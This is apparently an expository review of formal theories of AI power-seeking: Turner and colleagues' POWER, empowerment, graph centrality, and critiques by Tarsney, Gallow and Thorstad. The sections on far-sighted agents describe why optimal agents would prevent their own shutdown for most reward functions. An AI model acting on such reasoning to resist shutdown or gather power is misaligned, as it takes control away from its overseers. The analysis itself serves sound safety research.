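A 2020 version of the paper by Turner and colleagues gives a simple formula for "time-uniform" states. Moves must have certain results, and an early choice must never restrict a later one. More exactly, all the states the agent could be in after $t$ steps must either lead to the same next states or be states that it can never leave. Then

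$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\text{ of }|\text{REACH}(s,t)|\text{ draws from }X\big]$$

where $\text{REACH}(s,t)$ is the set of states the agent can reach in exactly $t$ steps, and $X$ is the distribution of rewards. When $X$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the best of $N$ draws is $N/(N+1)$ on average.

For example, Turner considers a state from which the agent can reach two states after one step, three after two steps, and only one from then on. Its POWER is

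$$(1-\gamma)\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{3}{4}\gamma\right)+\frac{\gamma^2}{2}$$

which is about 0.65 at γ = 0.5 and 0.50 at γ = 0.99. The early choices matter to a short-sighted agent, but to a far-sighted one the state is hardly better than a dead end.

The formula also implies diminishing returns. If the agent can settle permanently in any of $N$ states, a second option adds 1/6 to its POWER, a third adds 1/12 and an eleventh adds only 1/132. The gains shrink for any distribution of independent draws, although the rate depends on the distribution. POWER is therefore clearly higher for an agent with a few lasting options than for a trapped one, but almost the same for an agent with a thousand as for one with two thousand.

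In deterministic worlds that are not time-uniform, the formula gives an upper bound. The agent can at most occupy the best reachable state at every step, and often it can't do even that, because the route to the best state at one step may lead away from the best state at the next.

An older measure, empowerment, also depends on counting reachable states. It is the maximum information that an agent's next $n$ actions can carry to its later observations. In a deterministic world, this equals the logarithm of the number of observable states those actions can produce.

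Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires the analyst to pick the horizon $n$ arbitrarily, whereas the discount factor already describes how much the agent cares about each future step. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether $n$ is odd or even, so it never converges as $n$ grows. They also object that empowerment can fail to reflect how an early choice restricts a later one.

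A small example shows the second problem. An agent first moves to A or B, and then to X or Y, where it stays. In the first world, A leads only to X and B only to Y. In the second, A and B each lead to both X and Y. In both worlds, the agent can reach exactly two states from the start at every horizon, so its empowerment there is always one bit. But an agent that prefers A to B and Y to X can visit both A and Y only in the second world. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, its POWER at the start is about 0.62 in the first world and 0.67 in the second.

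Turner and colleagues accept that one might fix empowerment by measuring how much information actions transmit to whole trajectories instead of single observations. But they think POWER suits Markov decision processes better because it uses optimal value directly.

### The objection to centrality measures

In an appendix to the 2020 version on other ways of formalising power, Turner and colleagues also dismiss centrality in a few sentences. They write that there are many centrality measures, "none of which are appropriate", and discuss two: degree, which ignores the agent's control over anything beyond the immediate future, and closeness, which accounts for distance but not for control.

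The objection to degree is correct for every agent except a completely short-sighted one. As γ approaches 0, POWER becomes the expected best reward among the states the agent can occupy at the next step. With uniform rewards and $k$ such states, this is $k/(k+1)$. In the kite, where the agent can also stay put, the values are 7/8 for D, 6/7 for F and G, 4/5 for H and 2/3 for J, the same order as their degrees. At any higher γ, states beyond the neighbours also matter.

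Closeness works better than the objection implies in worlds like the kite, where moves are deterministic and reversible and the agent can stay in any state. When only one state gives a reward, and every state is equally likely to be that one, average optimal value ranks states by decay centrality, and the two adjustments in POWER don't change that ranking. For a far-sighted agent, this ranking is the same as the ranking by closeness. Distance is a good measure of control here because an agent that can reach a state can also stay there indefinitely.

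The agreement is less exact when every state has its own independent reward. If the graph is a tree, meaning that there is only one route between any two states, uniform rewards and γ close to 1 give

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)\approx\frac{n}{n+1}-(1-\gamma)\,\frac{S(s)-(n-1)}{2(n+1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of states and $S(s)$ is the summed distance from $s$ to all others. The agent heads for the best state and, at each stop on the way, loses on average half of the best reward. The ranking is therefore still the ranking by closeness. In a graph with loops, the agent can choose a route through better-paying states, so a state with many alternative routes may have more POWER than its closeness would suggest.

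The two measures can disagree completely when the agent cannot stay or turn back. Suppose the agent can move from state P to either of two rooms, where it then stays. From state Q it can move to either of two corridors, but both lead to the same dead end at the next step.

| Measure | P (two rooms) | Q (two corridors, one dead end) |
|---|---|---|
| Decay centrality | 2γ | 2γ + γ² |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 2/3 | 2/3 − γ/6 |

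Decay centrality is higher for Q at every γ between 0 and 1 because Q leads to three states and P leads to two. POWER is higher for P because an agent at Q can occupy the state it chooses for only one step. Turner and colleagues support their objection with a similar contrast between a graph where the agent can occupy its chosen state for a single step and one where it can stay there. We could fix decay centrality in this example by counting only destinations where the agent can remain. P would then score 2γ and Q would score γ².

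So the objection is right that closeness assumes arriving somewhere is as good as being able to stay. But it doesn't show that closeness is useless, since many state graphs meet this assumption, at least approximately. It also doesn't specifically address betweenness or eigenvector centrality.

The passage does not appear in the corresponding appendix of the later version. That appendix and Turner's thesis both compare POWER only with empowerment. The remark is therefore best treated as an early judgement about two measures, not as a result of the theory.

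### College or trade school

We can't infer from a state's high POWER that agents will go there, so Turner and colleagues define the optimality probability of an action. This is the probability that the action is optimal from a given state, at a given discount factor, when the reward function is drawn from a given distribution. Unlike POWER, it depends on where the agent starts.

*Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a blog post that corrected an early interpretation of the theory, explains the difference with an example from Rohin Shah. A school leaver can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school and enter a third. Trade school keeps all three careers open because its graduates can still go to college, while going to college first rules out the third career. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, going straight to college is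 optimal for two thirds of goals.

To put numbers on this, suppose that careers are permanent, that each pays an independent uniform reward, and that nothing else pays. Every career is two steps from the start, so the agent takes the direct route to the best one, whatever its discount factor. College is the right first move with probability 2/3. The POWER of college is also 2/3, since the agent there gets the better of two careers. The POWER of trade school is

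$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\gamma^2}{4}$$

because the third career is available at once and the other two take an extra step. This exceeds 2/3 when γ is above about 0.82, and it approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1. The table compares the measures at γ = 0.9, counting only the three careers as destinations.

| Measure | College | Trade school |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality probability from the start | 0.67 | 0.33 |
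| Source-specific betweenness from the start | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| POWER | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Decay centrality | 1.80 | 2.52 |

Source-specific betweenness predicts the agent's first move exactly. The shortest paths from the start to two of the careers run through college, and the path to the third runs through trade school. Decay centrality and POWER are both higher at trade school than at college. Neither accounts for how long it takes to get there, so neither reflects the detour that an agent bound for a college career would make by going to trade school.

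The match is exact only because the example is simple. If college and trade school had rewards of their own, a short-sighted agent would choose whichever had the higher reward. With independent, identically distributed rewards, each would be optimal half the time as γ approached 0. Betweenness depends only on paths, so it would still be 2/3 and 1/3.

Like the courier's café, trade school is still the better place to wait for a far-sighted agent that has to choose a school before it learns which career pays best, although agents that already know go through college more often.

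As the post acknowledges, the example rules out a proof that optimal agents always seek the future states with the most power. Predicting where they go requires knowing where they start. Turner and colleagues later added a counterexample with the same numbers to the paper. In the far-sighted limit, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal for a third of reward functions, while the other leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal for two thirds.

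Turner gave another example in an interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research. An agent can teleport anywhere on Earth except one location, and it can spend a step on an upgrade that adds the missing location. The upgrade increases the agent's power a little, but for almost every destination, going straight there is quicker.

An early theorem did connect the two quantities, but only loosely. A comment under *Clarifying Power-Seeking* explains it for uniform rewards. A state's POWER is the sum of contributions from the different routes open to the agent. If one set of routes contributes $2K$ times as much as another, it is at least $K$ times as likely to contain the optimal route. The theorem gives only a bound because a route's contribution is the probability that it is optimal multiplied by the average reward when it is, and that average varies between routes. The post calls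 the theorem somewhat tautological, since calculating the contributions requires knowing the probabilities.

Agents may also give up POWER on purpose. In the college example, an agent's POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2 when it leaves college and enters a career. Turner and colleagues compare this to a consumer who earns money to spend it. A rule that agents move towards higher POWER would therefore fail at the step where the agent reaches its goal.

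### Far-sighted agents and irreversible moves

Reversible moves limit how much POWER can vary between states. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, the states' POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with rewards between 0 and 1, the POWER of neighbouring states in the kite can differ by at most 0.01. D and J are four steps apart, so their POWER can differ by at most 0.04.

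As γ approaches 1, POWER becomes equal across any set of states that can all reach one another. In the kite with uniform rewards, it approaches about 0.91 at every state, the expected maximum of ten draws. A perfectly far-sighted agent in a fully reversible world would therefore have no reason to prefer one holding position to another.

Irreversible moves change this. In the far-sighted limit, rewards on the way to a permanent position don't matter, and POWER depends on which long-run patterns of behaviour the agent can still adopt. In a deterministic world, each pattern is either staying in one state forever or repeating a cycle. Turner and colleagues use the recurrent state distribution, the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state, which also applies to worlds with chance.

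Their main result, Theorem 6.13, concerns which of these patterns an agent will choose if its policy remains optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1. Suppose an agent could end up in either of two sets of long-run patterns, and that the patterns in these sets share no states with any of its other long-run patterns. If one set contains a copy of the other, with the states relabelled, then for most distributions of reward functions the agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set. In the AXRP interview, Turner describes this as a fork in the road between two separate sets of eventual outcomes, where agents tend to take the branch with more outcomes.

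"Most" here means that, for any distribution of reward functions, the inequality holds for at least half of the distributions produced by reassigning the rewards among states. So if a goal makes the smaller branch attractive, at least half of the versions produced by reassigning its rewards do not. The theorem gives every reassignment equal weight and does not establish that real designers would be equally likely to choose each one.

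The clearest application is shutdown. Turner and colleagues use a small gridworld from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. It has 11 states, including a terminal state that represents shutdown, and the agent can stay in any of them. A far-sighted agent goes to the state with the highest reward and stays there. If the rewards are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, each state has a 1/11 chance of being the best, so optimal policies avoid shutdown for 10/11 of reward functions.

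If the agent will be shut down unless it acts to prevent this, prevention is also optimal for 10/11 of reward functions. This holds however complicated prevention is, because a sufficiently far-sighted agent does not care about a finite delay. The share approaches 1 as more states are added in which the agent can settle.

The conclusion is weaker for agents that discount the future more. To prove the result for every γ between 0 and 1, Turner and colleagues require the options behind one action to contain a step-by-step copy of the options behind the other. For example, the right branch of a fork might match the left but also let the agent stay in one additional state. More reward functions then favour the right branch at every such γ. If the larger branch has more end states but takes longer to reach them, an impatient agent may prefer the smaller one.

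Centrality measures based on outgoing paths agree with the shutdown result, since they all rank shutdown last. They are less reliable for choosing between branches that both lead somewhere. Decay centrality approaches the number of reachable states as γ approaches 1, but a far-sighted agent's choice depends on how many lasting alternatives each branch offers. Suppose one branch leads to a one-way ring of a hundred states and another leads to two rooms where the agent can stay. In the ring, the agent can only go round and collect the states' average reward, which will be close to 1/2. The better of the two rooms gives a higher reward than that about three quarters of the time. Counting states can therefore favor the wrong branch, although Theorem 6.13 does not cover this comparison because a ring is not a relabelled room.

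Source-specific betweenness is a better predictor here if only permanent end states count as destinations. When each end state can be reached through only one branch and all end states are equally likely to be best, the share of shortest paths that run through a branch equals the probability that a far-sighted agent takes that branch.

These theorems all describe optimal policies. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal in realistic tasks, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent agent trained by reinforcement learning would seek power. Turner later extended the argument to many decision procedures that are "retargetable", meaning that changing their parameters can direct them towards different outcomes. He argues that even when these procedures are not optimal, most parameter settings can favour a choice that leaves many more outcomes open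 than the alternative.

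## How the results depend on the chosen states and goals

Two analysts can agree about how the world works and still get different scores from their state graphs, because each has to decide which situations count as different states and how likely each goal is. The theorems about far-sighted agents depend on the number of end states, so they are especially sensitive to how finely an analyst divides up the outcomes.

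### Adding a record of past actions

Ofer, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, raised a version of this problem with Turner. Suppose a student describes every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the analyst includes the blog in the state. The blog changes nothing else in the student's life. But two different histories can no longer lead to the same state, because the blogs differ. The state graph becomes a tree in which every state has the same number of successors. Ofer argued that all states then have equal POWER if each state has an independent reward.

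An example with four states (hall, off, kitchen and garden) shows the effect. A robot stands in the hall with two buttons. The first switches it off permanently, after which neither button does anything. The second sends it to the kitchen, and the door locks behind it. From then on, whichever room it is in, the first button puts it in the kitchen and the second puts it in the garden.

If the state also contains a log of every button press, including presses after the robot is off, "off" splits into many states. Being off with the log 1-1, for example, differs from being off with the log 1-2. Every state then leads to two new ones, and the branching continues indefinitely.

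| Measure | Off, no log | Kitchen, no log | Both, with log |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER, uniform rewards | 1/2 | 2/3 | equal |
| Decay centrality | 0 | γ | equal |
| Share of shortest paths from the hall to states at least two steps away | 0 | 1 | 1/2 each |
| Share of goals for which a far-sighted robot goes there first | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 each |

So the log affects the centrality measures as much as it affects POWER. The two branches of the tree have the same shape, so any score computed from the links alone is the same for both. Closeness also stops being useful, because the distances add up to infinity. Even decay centrality is infinite once γ reaches 1/2, since the number of states doubles with each step. If the log holds only a fixed number of entries, the scores are equal only between states with equally long logs, but switching off still scores as high as going to the kitchen.

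Turner, writing as TurnTrout, replied in *MDPs are not subjective*. He once accepted this kind of argument, but now holds that the agent's design and the dynamics of its task determine the state graph. A trained policy takes in observations and puts out actions, each in a particular format. Once engineers have fixed both formats, which states exist is a matter of fact. For example, when a ghost kills Pac-Man for the last time, the game shows a final screen. A sceptic could say that this screen is secretly five googolplex different states, in which case most goals would favour dying. Turner agrees that this would follow, but says that the claim about the screen is testable and false.

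This works well for a system whose inputs we know. It is less helpful to someone who has to draw the graph before the system exists, or who doesn't know how the system represents its surroundings. Engineers also choose the format, and different formats can produce different graphs for the same task.

Turner's other answer to Ofer concerns goals. If we carry the original reward functions over to the larger graph, each gives the same reward to all states that differ only in their logs, so a far-sighted robot still chooses to be off for 1/3 of goals. Convergence disappears only if we also assume that the robot is as likely to care about any detail of the log as about being in the kitchen. An analyst can apply the same fix to centrality measures by merging, before counting paths, the states that no plausible goal distinguishes.

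Ofer objected that a log need not be a separate object. In a deterministic world whose laws also run backwards, a complete description of the present generally determines the past, so the state already contains a record of the agent's actions. Turner replied that Ofer's log, unlike a security camera, keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent has been destroyed. If the robot's log stops when it is switched off, "off" is a dead end again with a POWER of 1/2, while the other branch remains a tree. The result about shutdown therefore still holds with an ordinary record of the past, although such a record can erase the difference between states in which the agent is still able to act.

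Thorstad raises a related difficulty by changing the world instead of its description. Replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by Turner and colleagues' theorem most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they accept this conclusion, the danger can be easily fixed by telling agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same, they give up the counting argument that made shutdown look unattractive.

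Turner's remarks about Pac-Man seem to commit him to the first answer, at least for optimal policies and for reward functions that treat Dreamland's states as separate. Thorstad is more sympathetic to the second, which seems right because few goals that anyone would give an AI system depend on which of a million sheep-counting states it is in. A count of states is therefore informative only when combined with a view about which goals are likely.

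### Giving some goals more weight

Closeness and ordinary betweenness give every destination equal weight. To compute POWER, an analyst must choose a distribution of reward functions, but the usual choice, independent and identically distributed rewards, also makes each state equally likely to be the best. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's post explaining the early theorems, acknowledges that rewards in realistic tasks are not distributed this way. For instance, if only candy gave a reward, agents would go to the candy whatever the rest of the graph looked like.

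The kite shows how much the weights can matter. A far-sighted agent that is waiting to learn its goal should minimise its expected distance to that goal. Suppose that J, at the end of the tail, is $w$ times as likely to be the goal as each of the other nine states. The weighted sums of distances are then

$$F, G:\;11+3w\qquad H:\;13+2w\qquad I:\;20+w\qquad J:\;29$$

and the other five states never have the lowest sum for $w$ of 1 or more. F and G are best while $w$ is below 2. H is best between 2 and 7, I between 7 and 9, and J above 9. In terms of probability, the best holding position moves from F or G to H when J's chance of being the goal passes 18%, to I at 44%, and to J itself at 50%.

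The main waypoint can also change. Suppose we draw the start and goal of each trip with the same weights, so each pair of states counts in proportion to the product of the two states' weights.

| Likelihood of each state | Best holding position | Main waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | F or G | H |
| J three times as likely as each other state | H | H |
| J ten times as likely as each other state | J | I |
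| H, I and J each a quarter as likely as each other state | D | D |

The links are the same in every row. D, which has the most links but was a poor waypoint when all states were equally likely, ranks first on both measures when agents mostly move around the body of the kite. H, which was never the best place to wait before, becomes the best after a fairly modest shift of weight towards the tail. An unweighted centrality score therefore contains an assumption about goals, even though goals do not appear in its formula.

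The defence of POWER is that it accepts any distribution over reward functions. Ofer thought we should weight reward functions by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues them, which would favour goals with short descriptions. Turner agreed that the definition allows such a distribution. Weighted versions of closeness and betweenness can do the same for goals of reaching a single state, but the weights are hard to find for any of these measures.

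The later theorems count reassignments of rewards, which avoids having to choose a distribution. In the robot example without the log, the rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to off, kitchen and garden in six ways. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, and the kitchen or the garden has it in the other four. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour the second button.

The count also works for beliefs about rewards, but is easy to misread there. Suppose engineers have trained the robot to want to be off, and we are 99% sure they succeeded. We should expect it to press the first button. The theorem still holds, because it compares our belief with the beliefs we would get by swapping the states around. In two thirds of those, the favoured state is the kitchen or the garden, but we don't hold those beliefs.

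Goals can also cluster in a way that makes the states less distinct. If the kitchen and the garden satisfy every goal equally well, they always have the same reward. With uniform rewards, being off is then best for half of goals instead of a third, just as if the kitchen and the garden were drawn as one state. Adding a state is therefore partly the same decision as adding a kind of goal, which is why Turner could answer an objection about states by appealing to rewards.

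### Options that cannot be ranked

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much we can predict without assuming anything substantial about an agent's goals. He models choices as finite decision trees that end in outcomes, and the agent maximises expected utility. Its utility function is drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function and almost never produces complete indifference. He assumes nothing else about the distribution, so the utilities need not be independent or uniformly distributed.

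Power here is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one option offers everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, such an agent will almost certainly choose it. Tarsney thinks this gives some support to the idea that survival is a convergent goal, since an agent that survives could roughly reproduce the results of its death by doing nothing.

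Most real options involve trade-offs, however, and for these he proves that no ranking of every pair of options can predict the more likely choice for all distributions of this kind. His proof compares two options, shown here with ten outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. The second lets it choose one outcome and raise its probability to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

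| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please takes the first option because it mainly wants protection from the worst case. An agent that is hard to please takes the second because it wants a better chance of the one outcome it values. Which option gives more power depends on which kind of agent is more likely.

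Every measure in the earlier sections, including POWER, closeness and betweenness, gives each state a number and so ranks every pair of states. Tarsney's result implies that any such ranking is wrong about some choices for some distribution of goals. The rankings can still be useful, but their accuracy depends on facts about goals that the graph does not contain.

The example depends on moves having chance outcomes. If every move has only one possible result and agents care only about which permanent end state they reach, a random agent is more likely to take whichever of two options leaves more end states open, much as in the theorem about far-sighted agents. In this special case, counting end states is therefore better justified than the other scores, provided that we have drawn the end states correctly.

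Tarsney expects the convergence thesis to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position could be better for it, whatever it wants, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, he thinks the thesis may be relatively uninformative.

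In the kite, an agent that cares only about where it ends up already has absolute power from every state, so Tarsney's result, like POWER in the far-sighted limit, does not favour any state over another. The result is more useful for network measures when a choice is irreversible, such as one between a position that keeps every outcome possible and one that rules most of them out.

### Random desires

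Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds even less instrumental convergence than Tarsney, who defends a weak version of it. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires we sample at random. Each possible world has the same expected desirability, the distribution is symmetric around that value, and how much the agent likes one world is independent of how much it likes the others. Under these assumptions, an agent facing a one-off choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either.

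With three or more acts, a small bias appears. Acts with more predictable results are more likely to come first. If desires are also normally distributed, the spread of an act's possible expected utilities is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if the agent performs act $A$. This is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for an even gamble between two worlds. A gamble averages the agent's likes and dislikes, which makes an extreme value less likely, and the best of several acts usually has an extreme value. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the chances of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%. No act in a three-way choice can have a chance below 25%.

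Gallow finds two further biases, towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that allow more choices later. He does not find a bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources as such. A state graph in which every action has only one possible result would not show the bias against chance. The bias towards later choices most resembles the theorems about end states. It is also the most relevant here, because instrumental convergence is mainly about getting into a better position for later decisions, which the results about one-off choices don't address.

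Gallow and Tarsney disagree about survival partly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow distinguishes "small world" decisions, where two acts can lead to the same world, from "grand world" decisions, where the description of a world includes the agent's act. He argues that real agents face grand world decisions, since an agent might care how it reached an outcome. In these decisions, a world where the agent is dead always differs from one where it is alive and doing nothing, so surviving no longer offers every outcome that dying does. Ofer's log has the same effect. We find less convergence as we describe outcomes in more detail and take goals that depend on those details more seriously.

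We probably should not take all such goals equally seriously. An agent could want to reach Lima only by a route that spells out a word on the map, but we have little reason to think this is as likely as simply wanting to be in Lima. Gallow sets aside the possibility that training makes some desires more likely than others, in order to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. His results therefore limit what we can infer from complete ignorance but leave open what we could infer from knowing how developers train AI systems.

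### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

Thorstad makes training central to his objection. He calls the claim that most reassignments of an agent's values favour some action "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on its own values and not on rearranged ones. The claim would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values, but that needs an argument. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a robber's values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

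He also objects that Turner and colleagues' theorems are about avoiding shutdown, which is much less extreme than disempowering humanity. An agent that wants to save the whales can have a lot of POWER without harming anyone.

The first objection also applies to an unweighted centrality score, which treats every destination as equally likely regardless of how agents acquire their goals. The objection does not show that AI systems will have harmless goals. The appropriate weights depend on how reliably training shapes goals, which we can't determine from the graph. If training shapes them reliably, we should weight destinations by the goals it tends to produce. If it shapes them unpredictably, something closer to equal weights may be reasonable.

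In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, describing the post as correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that it gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour. The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In practice, the reward determines how the training algorithm changes the system, and the resulting system need not be trying to get reward. A theorem about which policies are optimal for most reward functions may therefore be a poor guide to the policies that training produces.

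*Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, a later paper by Turner that the note mentions, requires only that we can redirect a decision procedure, not that the procedure is optimal. For example, the robot could choose between off, kitchen and garden by any rule that depends only on their rewards and not on their names. It might pick the best state, pick at random among the states with a reward of at least 2, or pick the worst. Averaged over the six assignments of the rewards 3, 2 and 1, each of these rules leads to each state a third of the time, so the robot avoids being off in two thirds of cases. The argument does not apply to a robot that always presses the first button, because that robot is not retargetable.

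This answers the worry that real systems are not optimal, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's, because it still counts all rearrangements equally, and training may favor some of them. It also supports some network measures more than others. The number of end states behind each branch can remain informative for agents that choose badly, as long as we can redirect them. Betweenness depends on agents taking the shortest route, and a retargetable agent may take a much longer one.

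## Simulated agents on grids and large graphs

The mathematics so far predicts that good holding positions have high degree for short-sighted agents and high closeness for far-sighted ones, at least when moves are reversible and goals are evenly spread. Several researchers have looked for such patterns by computing how useful each state is to an agent with no particular goal, using empowerment or POWER, and comparing the result with the state's position in the graph.

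### Empowerment and closeness

Empowerment is hard to compute in noisy worlds, but in 2008 Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *On Preferred States of Agents*, used the shortcut of counting reachable states, which works when every action has a certain result. If the agent can also stand still, its $n$-step empowerment at state $s$ is

$$E_n(s)=\log_2 N_n(s)$$

where $N_n(s)$ is the number of states within $n$ steps of $s$, including $s$ itself. For example, an agent on an open grid that can stand still or move in four directions can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is about 5.93 bits.

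Closeness depends on the same counts. If there are $N$ states and all of them are reachable, the summed distance from $s$ is

$$\sum_{g}d(s,g)=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\big(N-N_n(s)\big)$$

because a state $d$ steps away is out of reach at horizons 0 to $d-1$, and the right-hand side therefore counts it $d$ times. Closeness combines an agent's reach at every horizon, while empowerment uses its reach at one. We should expect the two to agree when reach at the chosen horizon is typical of reach at the others.

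In the kite, they often disagree. The table shows how many of the ten states an agent can reach from each starting state.

| State | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| F, G | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| A, B | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| C, E | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| H | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| I | 3 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| J | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

D has the highest one-step empowerment because it has the highest degree. H ranks first at two steps, although it is never the best holding position for an agent that discounts smoothly. F, G, H and I tie at three steps, and all states tie at four. The ranking therefore depends on the horizon, which Turner and colleagues criticize as arbitrary.

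Anthony and colleagues chose closeness because they thought it "most closely corresponds with the spirit of empowerment". *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes an earlier result from a 2005 study by Klyubin and colleagues, who used a 10 × 10 maze. Five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from 11 to about 46 reachable cells, and cells with higher empowerment tended to have a lower average distance to the rest of the maze. Anthony and colleagues described their own comparison with closeness as a "sanity check" on empowerment. They did not test closeness against degree, betweenness or eigenvector centrality, so their results can't show which centrality measure matches empowerment best.

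Their first world was an infinite grid containing an agent and a box that it could see and push, with a state defined by both positions. They followed every possible sequence of 30 actions from a state with the agent on top of the box, which gave a directed graph of 419,121 states. They calculated closeness for all of these, but compared it with empowerment only for the fewer than 2,000 states in which the box was still in the centre.

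Empowerment and closeness correlated strongly where the agent could reach the box within its horizon. On the empowerment map, values rise from 5.92 bits, equivalent to about 61 empty cells, to 7.79 bits, or about 220 states, because being able to move the box adds many possible outcomes. But when the box is too far to reach in $n$ steps, empowerment is the same everywhere, regardless of closeness, so an agent using three-step empowerment has no reason to approach a box ten steps away.

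Some of the agreement may come from how the graph was built. Exploration went outwards from the state with the agent on the box, so states near the box would be fairly central even if the box did nothing. Graphs built from 20 and 25 steps gave nearly proportional closeness scores, which suggests that the graph's size matters little, but these graphs started from the same state.

The second world avoided this problem. It was a scale-free graph, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few. Anthony and colleagues grew it to 400,000 nodes by adding one node at a time and linking each to three existing nodes, favoring those that already had many links. Two-step empowerment correlated strongly with closeness among the more central nodes, and three-step empowerment correlated even more strongly. The correlation weakened at longer horizons because paths in such a graph are short,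 so the agent could soon reach almost everything from anywhere and almost all nodes received the same score.

So a horizon can be too short to detect what matters or too long to distinguish between states. Anthony and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest $n$ and raising it until differences appear. This is practical for an agent exploring an unknown world, but it won't always find the best holding position. In the kite it would stop at $n=1$ and choose D, even for a far-sighted agent that would do better at F.

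Salge and colleagues consider it an open question when a local count predicts a global property such as closeness. It can't do so in general, since the world may be completely different just beyond the horizon. Regular worlds are more favourable, because the part within reach resembles the rest. Salge and colleagues also point out that the map of empowerment depends on what the agent can observe. The map is flat if the agent can push the box but not see it. If the agent can see the box but not push it, the box is just an obstacle, and empowerment is lower near it. The map is also flat if the agent can observe a record of all its past actions, for the same reason as in Ofer's blog example.

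Clements (2019) compared empowerment with three centrality measures in a master's thesis from the same university, *Empowerment and Relevant Goal Information as Alternatives to Graph-Theoretic Centrality*. He used a grid divided into six rooms and a map of streets in Soho, London, where he compared scores at 31 junctions. The table gives the correlations between empowerment and each measure.

| World | Horizon | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness |
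|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six rooms | 1 step | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Six rooms | 5 steps | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Six rooms | 9 steps | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Soho | 1 step | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Soho | 5 steps | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Soho | 9 steps | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

In the six rooms, empowerment correlates best with degree at short horizons, and closeness overtakes degree at eight steps, as expected. One-step empowerment here is the logarithm of the degree, so the correlation with degree at one step was guaranteed. In Soho, closeness correlates with empowerment at about 0.8 at every horizon, including one step. The centrality measures are apparently too closely correlated with each other at these junctions to show which one empowerment follows.

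Clements warns that although the correlation between empowerment and betweenness reaches 0.59 in the six rooms, the two maps look markedly different. Betweenness is highest at and around the doorways, which agents must use to move between rooms. A doorway has only two neighbours, so one-step empowerment gives it the same score as the corner of a room. At nine steps the agent can move beyond the doorway, which raises the doorway's score, but the scores of many nearby cells that are not on a route between rooms rise too.

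Clements also calculated relevant goal information, the least an agent must know about its goal to choose its next move well. It is high where different goals require different moves. In the six rooms, it correlated at 0.65 with closeness and 0.61 with betweenness, but only 0.25 with degree. A cell in the middle of a room can have many neighbours even though most goals require the same move towards the door.

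### POWER on grid mazes

In 2022 Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, published what he believed were the first experiments with POWER. He gave each cell of a grid an independent random reward between 0 and 1, found the optimal value of every cell, and repeated this for many sets of rewards. A cell's POWER is its average optimal value across these sets, after the adjustments in Turner and colleagues' definition.

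He used value iteration to find the optimal values. This algorithm starts with a guess for every state, then replaces each guess with the state's reward plus γ times the highest value among the states the agent can move to next, and repeats this until the values stop changing. The result is optimal behaviour for that set of rewards, but the algorithm has to update every state many times, which is one reason for keeping the worlds small.

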